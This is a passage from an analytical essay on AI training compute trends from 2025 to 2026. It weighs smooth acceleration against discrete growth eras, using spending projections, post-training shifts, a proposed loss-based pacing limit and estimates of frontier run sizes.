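Chip capacity could grow faster if companies spent more, but spending is already high. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1 per cent of world output. In June, it projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Further spending growth would then depend on borrowing, cash reserves or new investors. If spending stopped growing, the capacity added each year would still grow about 1.5× annually, because chips keep delivering more performance per dollar.

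OpenAI's plans imply a slowdown. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) converts the company's spending projections into compute and finds that growth stays near its 2018 to 2025 pace until about 2028, then slows. The figures cover experiments as well as training runs, and the conversion involves guesses about chips, prices and utilisation. Projections also change, as OpenAI's 2026 budget shows.

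Developers could also slow down on purpose. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the main stage of its training. Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and discussed the measure's drawbacks in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

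Such a limit could cause a real break in compute growth on a publicly known date. It could even make compute fall, because better algorithms reach the same loss with less compute. If algorithms improve 3× a year, a developer held at a fixed loss would need about a third as much compute each year as the year before.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

GPT-5, released in August 2025, was the first flagship GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a shift from pretraining to post-training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Post-training then teaches it skills such as reasoning and following instructions, and until recently it used only about a hundredth as much compute.

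Around September 2024, developers found ways to make extra post-training much more useful. Epoch roughly estimates that they could then cut pretraining tenfold and get the same performance. A model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could now cost $20 million to pretrain, with the same $2 million for post-training. OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more time and more compute for experiments, and it faced pressure from competitors.

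The number of chips was a constraint too. In Transformer's late 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of that year. Another hundredfold increase, in line with previous generations, would have required a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and probably tied up around half of those GPUs for three months. A hundredfold increase every two years means tenfold growth a year, which Josh You called unrealistic. Spread over three years, the same increase requires a little under fivefold growth a year.

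The shift to post-training could save compute only for a while. If post-training starts at 1 per cent of pretraining compute and grows tenfold every four months, a pace that Epoch AI cites, it matches pretraining after eight months. At that point, tripling post-training doubles total training compute. Epoch therefore expected a return to larger runs and thought GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You didn't expect a new pretraining run of 10²⁷ FLOP until 2027.

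GPT-6 Astra used nearly 10²⁷ FLOP, almost five times as much as GPT-4.5, so larger runs did return, perhaps slightly earlier than You expected. But other leading models stayed small, including most of Anthropic's. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in the Chinese technology press, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that the Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP included some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, and that many of them used far less.

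This was a surprise to people who estimate compute from outside. Epoch AI had given Claude Opus 4, from 2025, a speculative estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Either that figure was too high or most of the next year's models used less compute than Opus 4. In the discussion on backslashN's post, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have exceeded 10²⁶. Nesov nevertheless cut a forecast for Anthropic's next large model, whose pretraining the company has delayed to January 2027, from 6 × 10²⁷ to about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. (Part of the cut reflects a different assumption about numerical precision.)

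Neither description predicted that GPT-5 would use less training compute than GPT-4.5, though both allow for it because they describe a trend across many models. Grok 4, released a month before GPT-5, used more than either model. The drop matters more if the frontier is defined by performance. As Epoch AI notes, most state-of-the-art models in the 2.5 years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, which amounts to growth of less than 1.6× a year.

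The size of the largest run is a more direct test. If it grew steadily by 5× a year from Grok 4 in July 2025, it would reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Under the double exponential through the 2022 trend lines, it would reach about 2 × 10²⁸. The largest known run is nearly 10²⁷, about a fifth of the steady-growth figure and less than a twentieth of the double-exponential one.

That shortfall is evidence against acceleration at the frontier, but only weak evidence that the era of 5× growth has ended, because Grok 3 recently closed most of a similar gap. By the end of the fourteen-month lull before Grok 3, the record was 6.5 times below a 5× extrapolation from Gemini 1.0 Ultra. Anthropic also has three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, according to 机器之心, and their compute is unknown.

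Someone who prefers the eras description could count the arrival of reasoning models in September 2024 as another break. That would raise the base rate of breaks since 2010 from 12 to 18 per cent a year. It would also show how easily the eras description can be fitted to a surprise afterwards, which is a reason to write down beforehand what would count against it.

### What would tell them apart

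If acceleration is smooth, growth rates should keep rising for years, so a single fast year, such as one in which several delayed models come out together, would be weak evidence for it. Epoch's 90 per cent interval for frontier language models, 4× to 6× a year, implies a standard error of about 0.05 OOMs a year. If later estimates are equally precise, the growth rate has to rise from 5× to about 7× a year, a difference of about 0.15 OOMs a year, before the difference exceeds twice its standard error. Among the illustrative curves above, a rise of that size takes about three years on the hyperbola, seven on the double exponential and fourteen on the log-quadratic, so gentle acceleration could go unnoticed into the 2030s.

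If growth comes in discrete eras, the rate should hold steady and then change sharply. A fall from 5× to 2.5× a year would be visible fairly soon, because compute would drop another 0.3 orders of magnitude below the old trend each year. After three years the gap would be 0.9 orders of magnitude, about as large as the typical scatter of individual models. Showing that the change was sharp is harder, since the scatter can hide a transition that lasts several years. The evidence for a sharp change would be stronger if many developers slowed down within the same few months for a documented reason, such as an agreed limit, a collapse in funding or an interruption in the supply of chips.

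Forecasts based on the causes of growth suggest a gradual decline instead. Growth of 5× a year would fall to about 3.6× when training runs stop getting longer, to 2.5× when the largest developers can no longer take over chips from others, and to 1.5× if spending stops growing. Each limit could abruptly slow a single company's growth. But companies will reach the limits at different times, and some will find ways around them, so growth across all companies would probably slow over several years.

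A decline of that kind would count against both simple versions, because smooth acceleration requires the growth rate to rise and an era requires it to stay constant. An analyst could still divide the decline into three or four short eras, and that fit might well score better on BIC than a single line. To test those eras, the analyst could check whether their boundaries stayed at the same dates as more models were added to the data.
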